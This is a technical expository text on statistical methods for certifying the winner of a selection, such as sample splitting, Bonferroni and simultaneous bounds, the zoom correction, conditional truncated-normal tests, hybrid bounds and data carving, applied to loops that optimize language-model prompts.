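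High Confidence Policy Improvement, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, applies sample splitting to policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. Wu and colleagues count it among the statistical foundations of their own framework. The method uses records from an existing policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed, giving more weight to records whose actions the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to take. It uses one part of the records to find a candidate policy and the other to compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound is too low, the method proposes no change. The estimate for a policy very different from the old one may depend on a few heavily weighted records, which makes it noisy. The method therefore searches for a candidate that seems likely to pass the later test as well as perform well.

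### Splitting repeatedly and averaging

The result of a single split depends partly on which tasks happen to fall on each side. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, which splits the data repeatedly and averages the results, though this average measures something different from what a certificate establishes.

SIREN starts after a prompt optimizer has finished and its shortlist is frozen. It takes a pool of tasks that the optimizer has not used and divides it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half. Each prompt's accuracy on the scoring half, S(k), determines its weight:

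q(k) = exp(S(k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(j)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor the best prompts. SIREN multiplies each prompt's accuracy on the held-out half by its weight and adds up the results. It repeats this with new random divisions, ten in the main experiments, and averages the sums.

The divisions share tasks, so they are not independent, and the confidence interval must account for this. SIREN estimates how much each task affects the final average, both directly through held-out accuracy and indirectly through the weights. It then multiplies these effects by random normal numbers, repeats this 2,000 times, and bases the interval on the spread of the results. In simulations, going from one division to five narrowed the interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by another 4%.

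The interval is for the expected accuracy of a rule that picks a prompt at random from the frozen shortlist using these weights. In the main experiments, τ is 1 and accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so the weights are almost equal. If one of ten prompts scores 5 points above the other nine, its weight is 10.5% instead of 10%. The target is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, and the interval cannot certify the winning prompt, which is the one an operator would install.

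The theory also requires smooth selection, which means a small change in the scores changes the weights only slightly. Always choosing the top prompt violates this condition, because when two prompts are nearly tied, a single task can move all the weight from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues simulated two candidates on 500 tasks. When they always chose the top candidate, coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell as low as 89.8% if the candidates were close but not equal. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

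The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 open-weight models and four search budgets. The prompts came from random search or from DSPy, a library that optimizes prompts automatically. The table compares SIREN's estimate and the highest score on the shortlist with a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule. The last two columns show how many times each estimate agreed with the reference on whether tuning beat the default prompt.

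| Subject and optimizer | Highest score minus reference (points) | SIREN minus reference (points) | Highest score agrees | SIREN agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

The positive differences come mostly from how the reference is calculated rather than from the winner's curse. The reference uses the same table of scores as the estimates, so the column for the highest score mainly shows how far the best prompt on each shortlist is above a nearly equally weighted average of all the prompts on it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target for its own selection rule, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each got the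 direction right in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison still treats the existing questions as the whole population, so it does not measure how much the highest score would overstate accuracy on new questions.

Their simulations can measure that overstatement because the true accuracy is known. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 tasks, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals centered on SIREN's estimate contained it 94 to 95% of the time.

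In a small test on real questions, Zhang and colleagues reran the whole search 20 times for one model on the law questions, each time holding out about a fifth of them. SIREN's estimates averaged 0.66 points above the accuracy of its weighted rule on the held-out questions. The single prompt that the search returned did 0.35 points better than the weighted rule. A single split with the ordinary bound is the more direct way to certify that prompt.

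### Errors that fresh data repeats

A fresh sample removes the effect of luck in the ranking sample, but not errors that both samples share. Suppose a language model grades the answers and overrates long ones. If this bias inflates candidate k's gain over the incumbent by B(k), the measured gain estimates Δ(k) + B(k) instead of the true gain Δ(k). New tasks graded in the same way have the same bias. A candidate with no real gain and a bias of 3 points passes 44% of the time on 400 tasks, the same as an unbiased candidate with a real gain of 3 points. On 1,600 tasks it passes 91% of the time, so collecting more data makes the false certification more likely.

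The wrong task distribution has the same effect. If a prompt helps with benchmark questions but not with the questions users ask, a second sample from the benchmark will confirm the irrelevant gain. Even with the right grader and task distribution, the gain is an average. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that guarantees of this kind allow all the errors to fall on one type of case, so a certified change could still make results worse for one group of users.

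A ranking model can make grader bias much more harmful, because it learns to rank highly the candidates that the grader overrates. Suppose 20 candidates have no real gain, and the grader's biases toward them are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Certification uses 400 fresh tasks and the same grader.

| How the loop chooses the candidate | False certification |
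|---|---|
| At random | 12% |
| By measured gain on 400 other tasks | 40% |
| By measured gain on unlimited other tasks | 58% |

The error rate rises as the ranking gets more accurate, because a more accurate ranking by graded gain more reliably puts the candidates with the largest bias at the top. The two samples are independent in every row, so checking for duplicate tasks would not reveal the problem.

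Random grading errors are less serious than bias, since they average out and an ordinary standard error includes them if they are independent across tasks. To reduce the effect of bias, the loop can use a different grader for certification, such as human reviewers or hidden software tests, and hide its results from the ranking model. If the new grader's biases are equally large but unrelated to the old one's, the false certification rate in the last two rows falls to 12%. Reaching 5% would require a grader that does not favor any useless candidate over the incumbent.

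## Bounds that hold for every candidate at once

Sample splitting leaves some of the data out of the certificate. A loop can use all of its tasks both to choose and to certify if it sets a stricter bound for every candidate. It needs simultaneous bounds, meaning 20 lower bounds that are all correct together in at least 95% of repetitions. When all 20 are correct, the winner's bound is correct too:

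P(L(w) > Δ(w)) ≤ P(L(k) > Δ(k) for at least one k) ≤ 0.05.

The middle probability does not depend on w, so the choice can use the data in any way. The ranking model may have trained on the certification sample, and an operator may look at all 20 scores and adopt the runner-up because it is cheaper to run.

*Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* restates a theorem of Kuchibhotla and colleagues that bounds are valid after every possible selection rule if and only if they are simultaneous.

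The proof in that 2025 paper considers the least favorable rule, which picks a candidate with a wrong bound whenever there is one. *Inference post region selection* (2025) uses the same argument to show that nothing weaker than bounds that hold for every candidate at once is enough when the selection rule is unknown. A loop that picks the candidate with the best measured result from 20 equally useless ones in effect follows the least favorable rule.

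### The union bound

The simplest way to get simultaneous bounds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance equally among the candidates. It relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of the 20 bounds is wrong with probability at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, then

P(at least one bound is wrong) ≤ 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05.

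A standard normal variable exceeds 2.807 with probability 0.0025, so each bound becomes L = D − 2.807 × SE. In the running example, the threshold rises from 3.29 to 5.61 points. If the two versions disagree on 64 tasks, the exact test from the first section now requires a 44–20 split instead of 40–24.

The union bound holds however the errors are related. It is almost exact when they are independent. The chance that any of 20 useless candidates passes is then 1 − 0.9975²⁰ = 4.9%, compared with the union bound of 5%. When the errors are positively correlated, several bounds tend to fail in the same repetition, and the sum in the union bound counts that repetition several times. At a correlation of one half, the true error rate with the Bonferroni threshold is 3.3%.

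### Using the joint distribution of the errors

A loop that scores all candidates on the same tasks can estimate these correlations and recover the unused allowance. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) describes the standard method for two-sided intervals. In the one-sided version, the loop estimates the covariance matrix of the 20 measured gains from the paired differences, one per candidate on each task. It then draws many sets of 20 normal errors with that covariance, divides each error by its standard error and records the largest result in each set. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 2.807.

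| Candidates | Bonferroni threshold (points) | Joint threshold, correlation ½ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 7.1 |

A winner measured at 5.4 points would pass the joint threshold but fail Bonferroni's. The gap between the two thresholds is wider when the candidates are nearly copies of one another. With 20 candidates and a correlation of 0.8, the joint threshold falls to about 4.7 points.

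In the table, the threshold rises by only about two points from 20 candidates to 1,000, because the normal distribution's tail is so thin.

### Which candidates count

The correction has to cover every candidate that the search could have put forward based on the certification sample, including those it discarded. Suppose a loop measures 200 useless candidates, deletes the 180 with the lowest scores and applies Bonferroni to the remaining 20, which gives a threshold of 5.61 points. The chance of false certification is then 1 − 0.9975²⁰⁰ = 39%. Correcting for all 200 candidates raises the threshold to 6.96 points.

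Candidates that the loop discards without using the sample, such as prompts above a length limit, don't count.

This way of counting comes from research on regression. In *Valid post-selection inference*, Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) considered analysts who use the data to choose a regression's variables and then test the coefficients. Their PoSI method gives simultaneous intervals for every coefficient in every model the analyst could have selected. A variable's coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model, so 20 variables can produce 10,485,760 different coefficients.

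Many of these coefficients are closely related, which limits the size of the correction. For 20 variables and a known error variance, the two-sided 95% multiplier is about 3.02 if the variables are uncorrelated and at most 5.60 whatever their correlation. A Bonferroni correction over all the coefficients would give about 5.9.

Berk and colleagues acknowledge that PoSI is conservative for most selection procedures. They defend it because analysts often look at the data in ways they don't record, and no correction designed for a specific procedure can account for that. They also point out that searching for the model containing the most significant coefficient requires the full correction. A loop that picks the candidate with the largest D/SE does much the same thing.

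### When the pool has no fixed size

If the model never sees results from the certification sample, the number to divide by is the number of prompts it wrote and the loop measured. This holds even though a language model can write an unlimited number of prompts, because the list is fixed given everything that happened before the sample existed.

The count is larger if results from the sample influence later proposals. Suppose a loop tests ten prompts in turn and returns only pass or fail to the generator. With a fixed random seed, the first prompt is always the same, but there are two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and so on. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible prompts across the ten rounds, and Bonferroni over all of them requires 7.8 points. If the generator receives exact scores, the number of possible prompts may be too large for this calculation to be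 useful.

Weighted Bonferroni can cover even an infinite pool by setting each prompt's error level to 5% times a weight. A frozen language model can supply the weights, since the probabilities it assigns to all complete texts add up to at most 1. An edit with probability one in a million would need a measured gain of 10.7 points to be certified. Long prompts have far smaller probabilities, so this method is practical mainly for short edits. At such small error levels, the normal approximation is also unreliable with 400 tasks, so an exact test is safer.

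A few bounds can sometimes cover an infinite pool of candidates. Suppose each candidate is a random mixture of the same 20 fixed policies, such as one that uses policy A for 70% of users and policy B for the rest. The mixture's gain is the average of the policies' gains, weighted by the share of users each policy gets. If the lower bounds on all 20 policies' gains are correct, averaging them with the same weights gives a correct lower bound for the mixture, whatever the weights.

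A more general approach from learning theory replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how well the pool can fit random noise. Zrnic and Fithian prove a version in which only candidates with nearly the best measured performance contribute to this measure. The guarantee needs no normal approximation, but the margin is wide. For paired score differences on 400 tasks, the part of the margin that does not depend on the pool is already about 12 points.

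### The zoom correction

Bonferroni corrects as much for a candidate that is far behind as for one that is close to the leader. The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian introduced in 2024, corrects less for candidates that are far behind. Its intervals are two-sided, so the comparable Bonferroni multiplier for 20 candidates is 3.02 rather than the one-sided 2.81.

The method starts with a test of a complete hypothetical list of the 20 true gains. Let g(k) be the distance between candidate k's gain on the list and the highest gain on the list. The test accepts the list if every measured gain is within

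max(r, g(k)/2)

of the corresponding gain on the list. The set of measurements that pass is called the acceptance region. A candidate far below the top has a wide range, and its measured gain is very unlikely to fall outside it.

The active radius r is the smallest value for which a true list would fail the test at most 5% of the time. If all 20 gains are equal, r is the same for every candidate, 3.02 standard errors under the union bound. If three gains are equal and the other 17 are very far behind, nearly the whole 5% is split among those three. Each has two tails, so each tail gets about 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and r falls to 2.39 standard errors. If the joint distribution of the errors is known, simulation can give a smaller r.

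The wide ranges do no harm, because a candidate with one cannot win when the list is true and the test accepts it. Its measured gain is at most the midpoint between its true gain and the best true gain. The best candidate's measured gain is above that midpoint, because its error is at most r, which is less than half the gap between the two true gains. So the winner's measured gain is within r of its true gain.

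The true list is unknown, so the next step is to invert the test by collecting every list it accepts. This collection contains the true list at least 95% of the time. The last step is to project the collection onto the winner, whose lower and upper bounds are its lowest and highest gains across the accepted lists.

Checking every possible list is impossible, but Zrnic and Fithian prove that one list is enough for each possible value t of the winner's gain. If that list fails the test, so does every other list in which the winner's gain is t. The list sets the winner's gain to t and every other candidate's gain to either t or two-thirds of its measured gain plus one-third of t, whichever is lower. The other candidates' gains then make r as large as they can without causing the test to fail.

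Under the union bound, the distance from the winner's measured gain down to its lower bound is the largest r that solves

Σⱼ S(max{r, (G(j) − r)/3}) = 0.05.

Here G(j) is the winner's measured lead over candidate j, and S(x) is the probability of an error larger than x in either direction. The table shows this for the running example, with two candidates close to the winner and 17 further behind.

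| Winner's lead over the other 17 (points) | Multiplier | Measured gain needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.02 | 6.0 |
| 26 | 2.45 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 2.40 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 2.39 | 4.8 |

The lower bound improves on Bonferroni only if at least one candidate trails by more than four Bonferroni radii, which is 24 points here. Few sensible edits to a working prompt are that bad, but a broken edit can be, for example if it makes the model answer in a format the grader cannot read. The zoom correction is therefore useful mainly for loops that produce many such failures. Broken candidates may also have larger standard errors, and a version of the method allows for this.

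An adoption decision needs only a lower bound, so the relevant Bonferroni threshold is the one-sided 5.61 points. The zoom correction's threshold is about 0.8 points lower than that at best, and 0.4 points higher when no candidate is far behind.

Two-sided intervals can also hide errors in the lower bound, which is the bound that matters here. If two candidates are equally good and have independent errors, the ordinary two-sided 95% interval still covers the winner's gain exactly 95% of the time. But choosing the higher measurement makes the interval too high more often and too low less often, by the same amount, so the lower bound is wrong 4.9% of the time instead of 2.5%.

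### Locally simultaneous inference

Zrnic and Fithian's earlier method, locally simultaneous inference, also focuses on close rivals. It uses a small part of the error allowance to identify which candidates could plausibly have won, and the rest to construct simultaneous intervals for those candidates alone.

If the first step uses a tenth of the 5% error allowance, the method drops a candidate from the running example only if it trails the winner by more than 29 points. If three candidates remain, the multiplier is 2.43, slightly above the zoom correction's 2.39. If only the winner remains, the multiplier is 2.00 instead of the ordinary 1.96, because only 4.5% of the allowance is left. A refinement ensures that the intervals are never wider than the fully simultaneous ones.

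Locally simultaneous inference also applies to selections other than picking a winner. In one of Zrnic and Fithian's examples, the local correction made the confidence band about 1.5 times narrower for the parts of a 1,000-step time series that exceeded a threshold. But someone has to specify the selection rule in advance. If an operator rejects the winner for reasons nobody wrote down, locally simultaneous inference may no longer be valid, while Bonferroni still is.

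Zrnic and Fithian compared the two methods in simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, and the zoom correction always gave intervals at least as narrow as the other method's. They also tested both methods on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from two anonymous language models, and on a leaderboard of ImageNet image classifiers. For both leaderboards they used the union bound, because the models' scores depend on one another in ways that are hard to describe.

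For each leaderboard, they calculated a set of models that should contain the truly best one with 90% confidence.

| Measure | Models in the set, Bonferroni | Models in the set, zoom correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, win rate | 9 | 6 |
| Chatbot Arena, Bradley–Terry score | 2 | 1 |
| ImageNet, correct label ranked first | 3 | 3 |
| ImageNet, correct label in top five | 4 | 3 |

The Bradley–Terry score estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses, taking its opponents into account. These leaderboards include many weak models, which favors the zoom correction. A list of small edits to one prompt would usually have fewer candidates weak enough for the correction to ignore.

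### Certifying several winners

A company that launches many changes at once may accept a few mistakes if most of the changes are sound. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed the false coverage rate for this purpose in 2005. Suppose a procedure selects R candidates and V of their bounds are wrong. The false coverage rate is the average of V/R over repetitions, with V/R counted as zero when nothing is selected.

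When a loop selects R of K candidates, the method gives each selected candidate a bound with error level 0.05 × R/K. If the loop selects 5 of 20, each bound has an error level of 1.25% and the threshold is 4.5 points. The standard guarantee covers independent estimates and simple selection rules, such as taking every candidate above a cutoff.

Controlling the false coverage rate gives no tighter a bound than Bonferroni when only one candidate is selected. When R is 1, V/R is either 0 or 1, so the false coverage rate is the probability that the winner's bound is wrong, and the method reduces to Bonferroni. The false coverage rate is also a poor target when one bad change could do serious damage. A procedure that selects 20 candidates and gets exactly one bound wrong every time has a false coverage rate of 5%. If an operator then adopts only the most impressive of the 20, the bound for that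 candidate could be wrong every time.

Farzaneh and Simeone, who showed that sample splitting controls this rate, also offer a method that reuses all the data to bound the whole distribution of each model's results. It uses e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence against a hypothesis that average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true.

For each model, the method compares the observed distribution with every possible true distribution and converts the difference into a p-value and then an e-value. The confidence band keeps the distributions whose e-value is below K/(δR), where δ is the chosen false coverage rate. Let E(k) be the e-value of model k's true distribution. The band misses that distribution only if E(k) ≥ K/(δR), so

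1{band k is wrong} ≤ (δR/K) × E(k),

where the left side is 1 if the band is wrong and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over the R selected models and dividing by R gives

V/R ≤ (δ/K) × Σₖ E(k).

R cancels, and the sum can run over all K models because e-values are never negative. Each E(k) averages at most 1, so the right side averages at most δ. This argument holds for any selection rule and any dependence between models.

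This generality makes the method much more conservative when the list is short. The next table shows the results of applying the e-value step to ordinary p-values in the running example, using the most favorable conversion for each R. Bonferroni also allows any selection rule and any dependence, and its threshold is always 5.6 points.

| Candidates selected out of 20 | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold (points) | E-value threshold (points) |
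|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

The e-value method beats Bonferroni only when R is above roughly 2.72 × ln(K/δ). At δ = 5%, R must be at least 17 of K = 20 candidates, but at δ = 10%, it only needs to be at least 27 of K = 2,000.

Farzaneh and Simeone's synthetic experiments favor the e-value method in this respect because they select 1,000 of 2,000 models. With 100 observations per model, the e-value band extends 0.179 above and below the observed distribution. The paper reports 0.223 for Bonferroni, which matches a correction for only the 1,000 selected models. Bonferroni requires correcting for all 2,000, which gives 0.230 and slightly increases the e-value method's advantage.

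They also compared 43 ways of generating database queries with one language model and selected 30 of them. The e-value method guaranteed better performance than sample splitting did. However, the splits left only 20 to 40% of the data for certification. By their own formula, splitting gives narrower bands than the e-value method in this setting once it leaves about half the data for certification.

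An experiment on BIRD, another database-query benchmark, selected 5 of 10 configurations with a target false coverage rate of 10%. The measured rate was 37.2% for uncorrected bands and 8.7% for the e-value method. Noise in the reference distribution could explain this difference without selection bias. If the 200 tasks were split evenly between calibration and a held-out reference, as in a similar experiment, the two halves would differ by more than the uncorrected margin up to 37% of the time even without selection. For the wider e-value bands, the figure would be about 8%.

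## Bounds that condition on which candidate won

A conditional bound depends on how far the winner leads the runner-up. It is very strict when the lead is small and almost the same as the uncorrected bound when the lead is large. Bonferroni's threshold is the same whether the lead is a quarter of a point or ten points.

Its guarantee is also different. Simultaneous bounds ensure that the winner's bound is correct in at least 95% of all repetitions, counting every possible winner together. A conditional bound must be correct in at least 95% of just those repetitions that a given candidate wins, and this must hold for every candidate:

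P(L(k) ≤ Δ(k) | w = k) ≥ 0.95 for every k.

The average guarantee follows from the conditional one, because overall coverage is an average of the conditional coverages, weighted by how often each candidate wins:

P(L(w) ≤ Δ(w)) = Σₖ P(w = k) × P(L(k) ≤ Δ(k) | w = k).

An average guarantee does not imply a conditional one, because a candidate that rarely wins has little weight in the average. Suppose one of the 20 candidates has a real gain of 10 points and the other 19 have none. The winner is one of those 19 in only about 0.4% of repetitions. To win, a useless candidate must beat the one with the real gain, so its measured gain is usually large, and Bonferroni certifies it more than 40% of the time. The overall rate of false certification is still below 0.2%, so Bonferroni easily meets the average guarantee but falls far short of the conditional one.

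Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, show that no fixed threshold, however high, can give the conditional guarantee. The stronger the rival, the higher a useless candidate must measure to win, so for any threshold there is a rival strong enough that a useless winner would almost always pass. A conditional test therefore has to take the rivals' results into account.

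### Which guarantee a certifier needs

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) argues for conditioning because "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In its example, researchers measure many effects with a standard error of 1 and test only those with estimates more than 1 away from zero. If an effect is truly zero, the ordinary 5% test gives a false positive 5% of the time, but this counts the times when nobody ran the test. Among the zero effects that the researchers do test, the error rate is 16%. Bringing it back to 5% requires a cutoff of 2.41 instead of 1.96.

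Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that the right guarantee depends on what the user wants to know. If drug A wins a trial and the user then asks how well drug A works, they need a conditional guarantee. An average guarantee may be enough if they ask whether the winning treatment's efficacy has changed, whichever treatment won.

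Goeman and Solari argue against conditioning. They treat the choice and the test as one analyst's single procedure and judge it by what it certifies. Any procedure with a conditional guarantee also has the average guarantee, so an analyst who needs only the average guarantee can always certify at least as much, and often more. Conditioning also discards the evidence used to make the choice, even though winning is itself a sign that a candidate is good.

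In a simulation of 100 hypotheses, between zero and ten were real effects of 3 standard errors. A test of the winner with only the average guarantee rejected the winner's null hypothesis more often than the conditional test did, however many effects were real. The conditional test lost power as the number of real effects grew, because a second good candidate narrows the winner's lead. But if all the rivals are far behind, the conditional test can certify a winner that the average test would not.

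The average guarantee seems sufficient for deciding whether to adopt a change or keep the incumbent. The loop tests only the winner each time, so an average over winners includes every test it runs. The 16% in Fithian and colleagues' example arises because the 5% guarantee averages over tests that nobody ran. This problem affects 20 separate guarantees but not simultaneous bounds. The conditional guarantee matters more when people use the certificates for one kind of candidate separately. If complete rewrites seldom win, most of their certificates could be false without violating the average guarantee, which would then not protect a team that relied on them.

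### The truncated-normal test

The standard way to build a conditional bound is the polyhedral method, which *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) introduced for regression. The lasso chooses variables by setting some coefficients to zero. It arrives at a particular set of variables and signs exactly when the data satisfy certain linear inequalities, which define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The method works for any selection rule of this form, and *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) gives one-sided and two-sided tests. Picking the best-measured candidate is a simple case, because candidate k wins when D(k) ≥ D(j) for every rival j.

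Suppose the errors are independent, and consider only repetitions in which the rivals' measured gains are the same as those observed. Fixing them removes the rivals' unknown true gains from the calculation. Let R be the runner-up's measured gain. Candidate k wins exactly when D(k) is above R. Without selection, D(k) would follow a normal distribution with mean Δ(k) and standard deviation SE. Given that k won, it follows the part of that distribution above R, scaled up so that its total probability is 1. This is a truncated normal distribution. If the true gain is Δ, the probability of measuring D or more is

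p(Δ) = [1 − Φ((D − Δ)/SE)] / [1 − Φ((R − Δ)/SE)].

At Δ = 0, p(Δ) is the winner's ordinary p-value divided by the runner-up's. Because p(Δ) increases with Δ, a test that controls the error rate at zero also controls it for negative gains. The 95% lower bound is the value of Δ at which p(Δ) = 0.05. The guarantee holds for every set of rivals' measurements, so it also holds on average over them.

Suppose the winner measures 6 points, or 3 standard errors, and the runner-up 5 points, or 2.5 standard errors. Their ordinary p-values are 0.00135 and 0.0062. Bonferroni multiplies the first by 20 to get 0.027, which is low enough to certify the winner. The conditional p-value is 0.00135/0.0062 = 0.22, and the lower bound is −6.2 points. If the runner-up had measured only 2 points, the conditional p-value would have been 0.0085.

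The table keeps the winner at 6 points. For comparison, the uncorrected lower bound is always +2.7 points and Bonferroni's is always +0.4.

| Runner-up's measured gain (points) | Conditional p-value | Conditional lower bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | +2.6 |
| 2 | 0.009 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 0.059 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −6.2 |
| 5.75 | 0.67 | −42 |

A winner at 6 points receives a certificate only if the runner-up scores below about 3.9. The number of candidates matters only through its effect on the runner-up's score. With 20 equally good candidates, the runner-up is on average 0.9 points behind, so the bottom rows of the table are typical when no candidate is clearly better than the rest.

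Conditioning has the opposite effect on a losing candidate. In Goeman and Solari's formula, the runner-up's p-value, given that it lost, falls from 0.0062 to (0.0062 − 0.00135)/(1 − 0.00135) = 0.0049. A Bonferroni correction for the 19 losers raises it to 0.09, which is still below the winner's 0.22. The candidate with the worse measurement therefore appears to have stronger evidence than the winner, because the test does not use the fact that the winner came first.

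Sharing tasks makes the conditional test less strict. Suppose all pairs of errors have correlation ρ and all standard errors are equal. The quantity D(j) − ρD(k) is then independent of D(k), so it can be held fixed in place of the rival's measured gain. Candidate k wins when D(k) is above

(R − ρD)/(1 − ρ),

where D is the winner's observed gain. With ρ = ½, a winner at 6 points and a runner-up at 5, the cutoff is 4 points instead of 5, and the p-value falls from 0.22 to 0.059. Shared luck moves both candidates together, so a 1-point lead is more informative than it would be with independent errors.

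The calculation must include every step of the selection. If the loop puts a winner forward only when its measured gain exceeds some minimum, the cutoff is the higher of R and that minimum. The polyhedral method also applies when the ranking comes from an ordinary linear regression trained on the certification sample, because the regression's scores are weighted sums of the measured gains, so coming first is still a set of linear inequalities. Like locally simultaneous inference, the method needs a fully specified selection rule, so it does not cover cases where an operator overrides the ranking for unrecorded reasons.

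### Why the expected length is infinite

The −42 in the last row of the table is typical of very close races. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) proved in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that a confidence interval from a normal distribution truncated on one side has infinite expected length, whatever the true value.

The proof combines two facts. The first concerns how the interval grows as the lead shrinks. If the true gain Δ were far below the runner-up's measurement R, the chance of exceeding R by a small lead D − R, given that k won, would be about

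exp(−(D − R)(R − Δ)/SE²).

For this to equal 0.05, R − Δ must be about 3 × SE²/(D − R). Halving the lead, D − R, therefore doubles R − Δ, the distance to the lower bound.

The second fact is that small leads are not especially rare. The density of the winner's measurement just above the cutoff is positive, so a lead between 0.1 and 0.2 points is about twice as likely as one between 0.05 and 0.1. Each successive range is half as likely as the one before but gives intervals twice as long, so each adds about the same amount to the expected length. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected length is infinite. Kivaranovic and Leeb prove this for two-sided intervals, but the same argument applies to the distance between the measured gain and a one-sided lower bound.

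Kivaranovic and Leeb point out that an interval with infinite expected length can still be short with high probability. They also describe the upper tail, where the length exceeded once in 1,000 repetitions is about ten times the length exceeded once in 100. For the lasso, they found that of two polyhedral intervals, the one that is easier to compute always has infinite expected length. The other interval conditions on the chosen variables but not their signs, so its truncation set can be unbounded in both directions. When it always is, the expected length is finite.

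An infinite expected interval length matters less for a certificate than for a published estimate, because the loop keeps the incumbent whether the lower bound is −6 points or −600. The practical drawback is that a good candidate fails whenever another does almost as well, even if the two are nearly identical and either would be worth adopting.

### The hybrid repair

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) limit the length of a conditional interval by combining it with a simultaneous one. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives a version with only a lower bound, which is what a certificate needs.

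The method first uses a small part of the 5% error allowance, here 0.5 percentage points, to compute simultaneous lower bounds. For 20 candidates with independent errors, the bounds D(k) − 3.48 × SE are all correct with probability 99.5%. The second step computes a new bound for the winner, conditioning on both its win and the simultaneous bounds being correct. If the winner's simultaneous bound is correct, its measured gain is at most 3.48 standard errors above its true gain. The measured gain therefore follows a normal distribution truncated below at R and above at Δ + 3.48 × SE. The new bound has coverage 0.95/0.995 = 95.5% under these conditions, and multiplying by 0.995 gives 95% overall.

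As a result, the hybrid lower bound is never more than 7.0 points below the measured gain. When the winner's measured gain is 6 points and the runner-up's is 5, the bound is −0.8 instead of −6.2. When the runner-up's is 5.75, the bound is −0.9 instead of −42. A winner with a measured gain above 7.0 points therefore always passes, however close the runner-up is.

The hybrid bound gives up the conditional guarantee, and as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes, its coverage holds only on average over winners. It can therefore be compared directly with Bonferroni, and neither is always better. When all the rivals are far behind, the hybrid method certifies a winner at about 3.4 points, while Bonferroni requires 5.6. In the 6-to-5 race, only Bonferroni certifies the winner. Even with no serious rival, the hybrid multiplier is 1.69 instead of the ordinary 1.645, for the same reason as in locally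 simultaneous inference.

Simulations show a similar trade-off. In Zrnic and Fithian's earlier work on locally simultaneous inference, the width of conditional intervals varied greatly across repetitions, while that of hybrid intervals varied somewhat less. The hybrid intervals also grew with the number of candidates, because the simultaneous bounds that limit their length become looser. In the simulations of *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, hybrid intervals were still shorter on average than locally simultaneous ones in every setting.

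Andrews and colleagues also correct the estimate of the winner's gain. Their median-unbiased estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. In the truncated-normal model, it is the value of Δ at which p(Δ) = 0.5. For a winner measured at 6 points, the estimate is 5.9 points if the runner-up measured 2, and 3.9 points if the runner-up measured 5. They illustrated their methods with job-training programs chosen by estimated earnings effects and neighborhoods chosen by estimated economic opportunity.

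### Holding back some information from the choice

The conditional test is weak when the top candidates score closely, because the choice has used most of the information in the winner's measurement. Choosing with less information leaves more for the test. Sample splitting is the simplest way to do this, but it computes the certificate without the half of the data used for selection. Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, which also chooses on one part of the data but then tests on all of it, conditioning only on the outcome of the choice.

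Suppose the loop chooses on 200 tasks, on which the winner measures 6 points and the best rival 3. On the other 200 tasks, the winner measures 4 points. Each half has a standard error of 2.83 points. Splitting uses only the second half, and its p-value is 0.079. Carving uses the winner's average over all 400 tasks, which is 5 points, and allows for the fact that the first half had to exceed 3:

p = P(average ≥ 5 and first half > 3) / P(first half > 3) = 0.0056/0.144 = 0.039.

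The same candidate is chosen, but it now receives a certificate. Fithian and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, data splitting is a wasteful way to obtain a conditional guarantee because it conditions on more than the choice requires.

Another approach is to let the choice use all the tasks but add random noise to the measured gains before ranking them. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chosen candidate measured 6 points before the noise, and the best noisy score among its rivals was 5. With favorable noise, it could have been chosen even if it had measured less than 5, so there is no longer a sharp cutoff. The p-value becomes

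P(D ≥ 6 | D + noise > 5) = 0.027,

compared with 0.22 for a sharp cutoff at 5 points. This comparison flatters the method somewhat, because noise also spreads out the rivals' scores and the best of them will usually be higher than without noise.

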